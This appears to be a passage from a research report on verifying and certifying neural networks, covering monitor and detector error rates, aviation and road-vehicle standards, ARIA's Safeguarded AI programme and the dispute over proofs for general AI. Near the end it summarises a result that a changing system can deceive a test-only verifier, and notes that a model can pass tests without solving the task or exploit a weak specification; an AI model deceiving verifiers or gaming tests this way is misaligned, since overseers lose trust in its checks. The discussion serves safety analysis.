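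Without a monitor, the network made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images, by a strict standard of accuracy. The table gives percentages of all images. Its last column, calculated from these results, shows how many errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
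| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Inside the network | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors but rejected 41 per cent of the images, which is only slightly better than rejecting images at random. The monitor inside the network was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the position monitor. An aircraft outside the design domain violates an assumption even if the network finds the runway, so rejecting the image is correct for the purposes of a proof.

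Dario and colleagues also degraded the images. With the lightest random noise, the monitor of image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8 per cent of all images. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network made errors on 38.6 per cent of the images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. They conclude that monitors which reject so many correct results are not yet good enough for safety-critical systems.

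Other monitors learn to predict errors from past examples. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains one to recognise when an object detector has missed a person. This addresses the danger more directly than a test for unusual images, but the monitor is also a learned program, so its error rate again depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have worked mostly on detecting images that belong to none of the classes a network has learned. A detector scores each image for familiarity, and the developer usually sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts.

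In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors with a leading image classifier. On eleven older test sets, the best detector's miss rate ranged from 1.2 per cent for pictures of plants to 48.2 per cent on the hardest set. They then built a harder set from 655 pictures in ImageNet's own validation data that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The best detector missed 65.0 per cent of these pictures. All these figures are optimistic, because they chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results.

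Models that connect images with text did better when they could also compare a picture with names outside the 1,000 classes. With names generated by a language model, the lowest miss rate was about 51 per cent. With the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the new set, it fell to 6.0 per cent. The models could therefore recognise the unfamiliar objects, but only if someone supplied the right names in advance.

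Published results can also overstate how well a detector will work on new kinds of input. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors to unfamiliar images, then tested them on other images from the same collection and on images from a collection not used in fitting. The table gives each detector's AUROC, in per cent, for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones (50 is chance).

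| Detector | Familiar images | Same collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the network's internal features | ImageNet | 98.9 | 91.7 |
| No fitting | ImageNet | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Fitted to the network's internal features | CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.7 |
| No fitting | CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting made the detector worse at recognising images from a new source, because it had partly learned what one collection looks like. A deployed system encounters sources outside the fitting data, so the last column is the relevant one.

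Detectors have even more difficulty when familiar objects look only slightly different. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that most detectors scored 54 to 59 on small shifts of this kind, close to chance, and did better on large ones. Shifts in appearance can also cause detectors to miss new objects. In tests on shifted images in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), three established detectors missed 77 to 97 per cent of the unfamiliar objects on average, while DART, a newer method, missed 39 per cent.

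Developers may not need to know whether inputs have shifted if they can estimate how accurate the network still is. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for estimating this accuracy on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some types of shift, such as artificial image corruption, but none was reliable across the full range of real shifts.

The usual threshold also causes many false alarms. A camera that takes 30 frames per second would trigger 1.5 false alarms per second on familiar scenes. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this number, but a single cause, such as an unusual, harmless building, can trigger alarms in many consecutive frames.

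### Why independence and proximity are hard to monitor

Independence concerns how readings relate to each other, so no single reading can violate it the way one temperature reading can violate an assumption about temperature. If a sensor gives independent yes-or-no readings and both answers are equally likely, every sequence of twenty readings, including twenty yeses, has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. The run of yeses is suspicious only because people have a particular kind of dependence in mind. A monitor also has to look for particular patterns, and it can miss other kinds of dependence. The exchangeability tests described earlier have the same limitation.

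Checking for identical distribution takes time. Suppose a dangerous situation becomes twice as common, rising from 1 to 2 in every 10,000 camera frames. After 100,000 frames, a monitor would have counted about 20 cases instead of 10, which is fairly good evidence of a change. At 30 frames per second this takes nearly an hour, or much longer if neighbouring frames show the same event, and by then the car has already been in the situation many times.

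Proximity is hard to monitor for a different reason. A car's camera supplies plenty of similar images, but nobody labels them while the car is driving. If the network gives two similar images different labels, the monitor can't tell an error from a real change, such as a traffic light turning from red to green.

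## How certification in aviation and road vehicles treats these assumptions

To sell an aircraft, manufacturers have to convince an authority that it is safe enough for its stated use. This process, called certification, relies on two kinds of evidence. For hardware that breaks at random, engineers calculate how often a dangerous failure will occur and compare the result with a limit, which Kaindl and Kramer call the tolerable hazard rate. For software, authorities mostly examine how the developers worked. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, assumes that rigorous development reduces the risk from software errors to an acceptable level, and does not explicitly estimate their probability.

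A learned component fits neither category well. Its mistakes come from development, as programming errors do, but developers can count them on a test set and report a rate, as they do for hardware. Kaindl and Kramer think this may eventually give learned components better safety evidence than conventional software, for which engineers usually calculate no failure probability. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 does describe a way to estimate one from software's record in service, but the record must come from exactly the same program, so retraining a network would mean starting a new record.

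### Where a proof fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. The table shows what one could contain for the cruise-control example, in which a car approaches another at speed v, can brake at a rate B and decides every T seconds whether to brake. The overall claim is that the collision rate is below the limit.

| Claim | Evidence | Can a proof establish it? |
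|---|---|---|
| Braking whenever the gap is at most vT + v²/(2B) prevents a collision | Mathematics | Yes, if the car ahead keeps its speed |
| The network brakes in all those cases | A verifier's result | Yes, for the network as analysed |
| The computer calculates what the verifier analysed | Rounding bounds and hardware tests | In part |
| The speed reading is accurate to within 5 per cent | Measurements on many sensors | No |
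| The road has enough grip for the braking rate B | Friction data and a monitor | No |
| The car ahead does not brake suddenly | Traffic data | No |

The risk bound in the previous section implies that the overall claim holds if the failure rates of the unproved claims add up to less than the limit. Otherwise, the developer has to show that few of those failures cause a collision.

Kaindl and Kramer criticise two neural network papers that claim "safety verification" but verify a kind of robustness. Robustness can support a claim about the network, but the car's safety depends on every row in the table.

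In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, allows developers to replace some tests of conventional software with formal analysis. They must justify that the method is sound, and describe and justify every assumption, including those about the target computer. Valentin notes that engineers can derive assumptions about a physical system from basic principles or confirm them by experiment. The formula for braking distance, for example, comes from mechanics, but no comparable theory explains why two similar camera images should have the same label.

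There also needs to be evidence that the verifier itself is reliable. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) states that if people rely on an AI-based tool's output in a safety-related activity without checking it independently, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning applies to neural network verifiers, because the organisers of the verification competition usually can't check a reported proof.

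### The aviation documents in late 2026

The main aviation documents on machine learning are still guidance or drafts. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with a person (Level 2). EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive, although it can refer to them in individual certification projects. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, advanced automation, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

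EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first step towards binding rules, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) calls it the first element of a two-stage proposal. EASA still described it as a proposal in its conference paper of September 2026. Valentin reports that under its original 2020 roadmap, EASA aimed to approve systems by 2025 that assist pilots or work with them.

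Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page on the EUROCAE website, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

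The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which developers freeze before use, from learning systems, which continue to change. It sets out principles and plans, not detailed requirements for approval.

### What developers have to show

The table compares EASA's Issue 02 with the seventh draft of ED-324.

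| Topic | EASA, Issue 02 | ED-324 / ARP6983, Draft 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Separate training, validation and test sets that represent the conditions of use | Data quality set by requirements for the whole system |
| Conditions of use | Stated parameters and ranges, reviewed by experts | A clearly bounded learned component inside a conventional system |
| Robustness | Sufficient robustness, with edge cases identified | Performance that meets set thresholds |
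| Target hardware | Tests of the version that will run, as well as the trained model | Sensors, graphics processors and memory treated as random hardware |
| Learning after deployment | Only tested and approved versions in use, with checks for drift | None |

EASA defines representative data as data that developers have sampled independently and "according to the right distribution". It thus makes the i.i.d. assumption explicit and asks developers to support it. EASA suggests standard statistical tests for single quantities, such as altitude or image brightness, but testing each quantity separately can miss gaps in their combinations. Suppose a system will operate equally often in summer and winter, and equally often by day and by night in each season. A test set with 500 images from summer days and 500 from winter nights has the right share of each season and each time of day, but it contains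 no winter days or summer nights.

EASA also suggests dividing the conditions into boxes and counting the data points in each one, which would reveal this gap. But with ten parameters and ten ranges for each, there are 10 billion boxes, and nearly all would be empty in any realistic data set. EASA therefore expects most assessments to need extensive expert judgement. It also acknowledges that reliable information about the distributions in the conditions of use is hard to get. A new system has no record of its own inputs, so the "right distribution" remains an assumption.

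For less critical functions, EASA would accept some overlap between training and test data. But the two sets can be too similar even if they share no records. In the NAVSIM driving benchmark, most test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

ED-324 also depends on representative data, because SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds.

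EASA distinguishes the operating domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned component. The ODD can be narrower, since an aircraft may be allowed to fly in heavier rain than the neural network that processes its camera images can handle. EASA therefore asks developers to specify how the system will monitor the ODD and detect unfamiliar inputs. It also suggests including sensor effects in the ODD, such as blur from a vibrating camera, which shows how an assumption about the platform depends on the environment.

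Experts then review whether the list of parameters is correct and complete, but they may miss the same condition the developers missed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that developers receive no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a method.

Robustness has a broader meaning in certification than in most verification research. Slides by Collins Aerospace (2023), an aircraft supplier, give inputs near the boundary of the ODD as an example and compare them with the abnormal inputs that developers already use to test conventional software. EASA asks for edge cases, corner cases and outliers. Proofs of local robustness contribute little to this requirement unless the balls they verify cover the relevant part of the ODD.

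Both documents treat deliberate attacks separately from ordinary robustness. EASA covers poisoned training data in a different part of its paper. ED-324 leaves information security out of its first issue, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on it. A developer who follows only ED-324 would therefore still assume that nobody tampers with the system.

EASA wants developers to run the test set on both the trained model and the inference model, which is the version prepared for use on the target hardware. This would reveal a conversion error that affects many inputs, but not rounding errors like those in Murray's altered MNIST network, whose accuracy hardly changed.

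ED-324 treats failures of the supporting hardware as random, so developers can use ordinary hardware failure rates. Those rates do not cover rounding errors or the network's behaviour after a sensor fails.

ED-324 rules out learning after deployment, so its users can rely on fixed weights. EUROCAE has scheduled a report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027, and the committee intends to cover more techniques in a second issue. A frozen network can still become less accurate when its surroundings change. EASA calls this model drift and recommends looking for it in recorded data, so some flights with the changed inputs will already have taken place.

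ED-324 also limits how much harm a learned component can do. Aviation assigns development assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Draft 7 applies only up to level C, which covers failures classed as "major". For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for such failures is one in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule for rare failures, showing that a component meets this limit takes 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft would reach in a year if each flew 3,000 hours. The cap therefore restricts learned components to uses where experience in service could reveal a false assumption.

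### Formal methods on a bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace ran a joint project, ForMuLA, that applied formal methods to a neural network and published its report in April 2023. The network estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, and its output is for maintenance on the ground. They combined formal methods with statistical techniques to examine data quality and check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks and more inputs.

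A typical requirement on intended behaviour is that the estimated life must not increase when a reading that indicates wear goes up. For a reading x and a network f, this means

if x′ ≥ x, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

A network that estimates a bearing's remaining life from vibration readings can be required never to give a longer estimate for a higher reading. The verification competition includes similar specifications. A verifier can prove that the network follows this rule for every pair of readings within a stated range, but a network that outputs "500 hours" for every bearing also satisfies it. To show that the estimates are accurate, developers need data from bearings whose actual lifetimes are known. The rule also assumes that a higher reading means more wear, which is false if a loose sensor produces the extra vibration.

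Verifying a component used on the ground requires fewer assumptions. The estimate does not steer the aircraft, so the proof needs no model of flight, and technicians can inspect a bearing if they doubt the result. But the readings must still be accurate, the bearings in service must resemble those in the data, and the computer must run the network that the verifier analysed.

Engineers at Collins Aerospace have since worked on proving how well a network generalises. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a formal bound on the error for unseen inputs, in place of the usual statistical bound with a confidence level. A simple way to get a bound of this kind uses Lipschitz constants. Let g(x) be the true remaining life, x₀ the closest test case, and d the distance between x and x₀. Then

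|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| + (L + M) · d,

where L and M are Lipschitz constants for f and g. Suppose the error at the test case is 20 hours, L is 30 hours per unit of vibration, M is 50 and d is 0.5. The error at x is then at most 20 + 80 × 0.5 = 60 hours.

A verifier can calculate L from the weights, but M describes the bearings, so engineers have to justify it from physics or experiments. The formula also requires a single true lifetime for each set of readings. If two bearings with identical readings fail 200 hours apart, no function g exists, and any estimate will be wrong by at least 100 hours for one of them.

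EASA has continued the work in a larger research project, MLEAP, with the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE. EASA lists three test cases: speech recognition in air traffic control, visual inspection for maintenance, and drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, the system in which Bak and Tran found collisions.

### Road vehicles and the crash in Tempe

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls, so voluntary standards are important. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faulty electronics. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera network failing to recognise an unusual vehicle. Developers who follow it look for conditions in which the intended function is inadequate, including conditions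 they do not yet know about. Kaindl and Kramer note that an annex to its predecessor mentioned a few problems with machine learning, including bias in the collected data.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. It covers both the data and the argument that the AI component is safe. It is a publicly available specification, so it has not gone through the full process for an international standard.

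UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, but it does not prescribe a particular technology or a maximum failure rate. Developers must also define measurements that show during use whether the claims in the safety case still hold. They can use these measurements to compare their assumptions about traffic with what the vehicles encounter.

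A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a system's design rests on a wrong assumption about its environment. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The investigators found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

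They gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. They also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. So the false assumption about pedestrians was one of several causes, and the driver was there to prevent this kind of accident.

Nobody had claimed a formal proof for Uber's system, but a proof could have contained the same mistake. If Uber had verified its software against a model in which pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the theorem could have been correct without covering this situation. Verifying the network more thoroughly would not have helped, because the error was in the description of the environment.

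### Whether the existing standards are enough

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE believes that aviation needs new standards for machine learning. Its *Statement of Concerns* examines why existing standards, according to SAE International, "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI in safety-critical systems. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports the same conclusion. The committee's main argument is that neural networks lack the traceability of conventional software. Developers can trace each part of conventional source code to a requirement it fulfils, but nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network, and people can't directly understand the design as a whole.

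Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel disagree for systems whose failure would do little harm. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021), they argue that such a system can meet all the objectives of the existing standards if its developers accept some restrictions on how they work. This view is plausible at level D, where DO-178C does not require developers to trace source code to detailed requirements. DO-178C does require this at level C, the next level up and the highest in ED-324, so the committee's objection is much stronger there.

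The committee's draft adds rules for the learned component and leaves the standards for the rest of the aircraft unchanged. Once a frozen model is in use, the draft treats it as ordinary software that is either qualified or not. Both sides agree that learned components should be frozen and limited to less critical functions. They differ mainly on whether developing these components requires separate rules.

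Even for a frozen component, whether developers can write complete requirements depends on the task. A network that replaces a lookup table has a reference for every entry, so its developers can write exact requirements and check the network against them. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a task for which the industry wants machine learning because conventional engineering cannot readily solve it. A network for this task can be just as small, and also frozen, but its developers have no complete requirement to check it against. They have to rely on data, and the existing software standards were not written to judge whether data are representative.

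## The dispute over proofs for general AI systems

The aviation drafts restrict learned components to narrow tasks under stated conditions. A general AI system, such as a language model that writes programs and operates other software, has no comparable limits on what it may do or affect. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give even such systems quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three parts:

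- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The cruise-control proof already has this form. Its world model is a set of equations for speed and braking, its specification rules out collisions, and a verifier shows that the network brakes when it has to. The i.i.d. assumption is also a world model, though a very simple one. A guarantee for a general AI system would need a far larger world model.

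### What became of the plan at ARIA

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that enforce such guarantees.

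The plan has since changed substantially. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the task. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

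According to the website of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are correct. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA is therefore now mainly using AI to verify other systems, rather than trying to verify general AI. This is more tractable because a program's behaviour follows from its code. But ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to a failed attempt at a guarantee, so the change doesn't show whether the original idea can work.

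### The case against strong guarantees

Both sides of the dispute discuss machines that build DNA to order. Suppose a manufacturer wants to prove that its machine never produces DNA that harms people.

Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody can describe the relevant biology accurately enough. To predict the effects of an unknown virus, a model would have to simulate its course through a human body, perhaps for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms.

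The model would also need data about its starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of about one millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and one of a whole brain at the same level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

Critics also point out that existing proofs about physical missions cover little. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal errors, not that the landing would succeed. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one estimate attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce failures from 50 to 40 per 100 missions.

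Even with a correct proof about the DNA machine, the buyer would still have to inspect the hardware to establish that the machine delivered is the one the proof describes. Ammann also lists this as an open problem.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, raises a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. In his view, guaranteed safe AI replaces the task of arguing directly that an AI system is safe with the task of convincing others that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer developers to spend that time on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

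This objection would remain even if someone built an excellent model of human biology. A proof that starts from the model cannot show that the model is right, so anyone relying on the proof would still need experiments to test the model.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verifiers can't usefully handle even a small language model with a few billion parameters. Lipschitz certificates now exist for image classifiers with 2 billion parameters, but only for networks designed to be certified. They establish only local robustness, which doesn't show that a language model's actions are safe.

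AI researchers also use the term "world model" for a network that learns to predict what will happen next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why such predictions are not enough to supply the missing description. A safety argument has to cover what happens when conditions or actions change, and learned models mostly capture correlations. For example, suppose fog does not raise the accident rate in the training data because drivers slow down. A model could predict accidents accurately from these data and still fail to show that a car that keeps its speed in fog is dangerous.

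### The replies, tried on the DNA machine

Supporters reply that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. The DNA machine could contain a small, separate program that compares every order with a list of known pathogens and blocks any match. Existing methods could plausibly prove that the program never lets a listed sequence through, and the proof would need no biology. This guarantee is useful but much weaker than "never produces DNA that harms people", because it doesn't cover harmful sequences missing from the list.

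Another reply is that a world model can be conservative instead of accurate. Let R be everything that can happen in reality, M everything that the model allows, and S everything that is safe. Then

if R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The model may allow many things that never happen, as long as it leaves out nothing that does. The cruise-control proof uses this when it assumes only a minimum grip on the road. For the DNA machine, the manufacturer could treat every unknown sequence as harmful and build only approved ones. The proof then doesn't have to predict what an unknown sequence would do, although someone must still establish that the approved ones are harmless. The cost is that scientists could no longer order new sequences, which they need for much of their research.

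Supporters also point out that cryptography and aircraft control already rely on conditional guarantees. A cryptographic proof typically shows that breaking a system would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. The manufacturer could use such a system to prevent anyone without a secret key from changing the list of pathogens undetected. The condition is credible because specialists have tried for decades to break systems of this kind. A model of how arbitrary DNA affects people has no such record. Even in these two fields, attackers broke WPA2 without contradicting its proofs, and a collision-avoidance prototype with many proved properties still allowed collisions.

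Finally, a monitor could detect that the world model is wrong and switch the system to a safe mode. Ammann includes such monitoring in ARIA's plan as an additional layer of defence. Monitoring helps if the error can be detected before the harm occurs. The DNA machine could check whether it has built the sequence the customer ordered, but if that sequence turns out to be dangerous, the harm comes after the DNA has left the machine.

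The replies therefore work for claims about what the machine does, but mostly fail for claims about all its possible consequences. The same is true of software. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it never sends a message that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database is much harder, because the verifier would need an exact model of every database the program might contact. An AI system with unrestricted internet access could contact any of them.

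The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different claims. Critics often attack the claim that the DNA is harmless, while supporters defend the claim that the machine cannot build listed pathogens.

### What the impossibility results prove

Some researchers argue that guarantees for general AI are impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases this argument on classical theorems about what computers can decide. The table summarises its main results.

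| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it correctly? |
|---|---|
| Does an arbitrary program behave safely on every input? | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Does one particular finite system behave safely? | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Is a statement true of every finite system, however large? | No, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem |
| Does an arbitrary program stay as safe or unsafe as it was when it modifies itself? | No, for certain rules of modification that can make a safe program unsafe |

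Rice's theorem has a short proof. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any program is safe. Suppose also that a program that never produces an output counts as unsafe. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops, behaves like a known safe program. The new program is safe exactly when M stops, so the algorithm could tell whether any program will stop, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. If producing no output counts as safe, the same argument works with a known unsafe program instead.

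The theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. A sound verifier may reject some safe programs, as interval propagation does, and engineers can then redesign a rejected program until the proof succeeds. A frozen neural network is also much simpler than an arbitrary program because it always produces its output after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent that can run indefinitely and execute programs it has written is closer to an arbitrary program. Its developers would have to restrict it, for example by letting it run only programs that come with a safety proof.

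Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite systems with no upper limit on their size. Gumbau Mezquita applies it to AI because a system that modifies itself could reach many different configurations. But any real computer has limited memory, so the number of configurations is finite. That number may still be far too large to search, as with the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess, but a proof doesn't have to examine cases one at a time, as the braking example showed.

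Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the result on self-modification that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe and decide whether its next modification will keep it safe. This does not follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification removes all answers except the one for input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable part is whether the program was safe to begin with. The weaker conclusion that prediction is impossible for some rules of modification is correct. One such rule keeps a program safe only if another calculation eventually stops.

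Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers can avoid such rules by allowing only a small, fixed set of modifications, or by stopping the system after each change until a verifier has checked it. He regards both as sacrifices, because the first makes the system less general and the second makes it wait. That is fair, but it also means that his theorems don't rule out safe systems whose developers accept either limitation.

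He also proves that a changing system can deceive any verifier that observes its behaviour on a limited number of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a verifier that reads a network's weights is not limited in this way.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a three-page summary of ongoing work, states two other results without full proofs. One concerns the problem of deciding whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning under given constraints. Young reports that even a simplified version is NP-complete. The argument converts a standard logic problem into a set of ambiguous terms with two meanings each. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves all such problems quickly. But verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete,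 and α,β-CROWN still settled 94 per cent of the competition's instances.

Young's other result concerns specifications of concepts such as harm. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful and I what the specification says about it. H(O) measures the uncertainty about O in bits, and I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young states that for any ambiguous concept outside the system,

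I(O; I) < H(O).

This means the specification always leaves some cases undecided. The inequality follows if some uncertainty about harm always remains after the specification is known, but that premise is close to the conclusion itself.

A specification can also be incomplete in this sense and still prevent all harm. Suppose one of eight equally likely actions is harmful, and the specification forbids that action and one harmless one. Then H(O) is about 0.54 bits and I(O; I) about 0.29 bits. The specification removes only 54 per cent of the uncertainty, yet it blocks the harmful action. The effect of its incompleteness is that the system cannot take one harmless action.

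Young proposes a similarly cautious remedy, in which hardware would limit a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker cuts the current. Engineers can express such limits exactly, which makes them well suited to proof. The limits would do little to restrain a system that causes harm by sending messages.

### Proofs written by AI

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI to supervise another cannot help, because the supervisor must be as general as the system it checks and therefore needs its own supervisor. Proofs avoid part of this problem because even when finding a proof takes great ability, a much simpler program can check it.

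Murray used this division of labour in his work on rounding errors. He developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and Rocq checked every step. He audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements himself, because Rocq cannot check whether they express what he meant. AI also wrote his Python certifier, which remains unverified.

AI has already made some proofs easier to write, as AutoOPT's convergence proof also suggests. It is making software easier to write too, which increases the amount of code that needs checking. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA's eight projects should show whether AI can also reduce the effort that proofs require for large systems already in use.

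Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on such tasks. A model can sometimes pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but according to ARIA's interview with him, a proof has to cover all cases. The model can still exploit a badly written specification. For example, if the DNA machine's list of pathogens is empty, the statement "the machine never builds a listed sequence" is true and easy to prove.

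Making proofs easier to produce reduces risk when the proofs replace assumptions, as Murray's work does for rounding. Suppose two of the five assumptions in the earlier risk calculation concern software and arithmetic. If proofs replace them, the bound on harm falls from 5 to 3 in 10,000 per hour. Making those proofs even easier would not lower the bound further, because the remaining assumptions concern the physical world.

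If proofs took less work, developers could also repeat them whenever they retrain a network, or try them under many different assumptions. For the cruise control, they could gradually lower the assumed friction until the proof fails, which would show how much grip the car needs. They would still have to measure how often roads are more slippery than that. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. Part of ARIA's programme develops tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.
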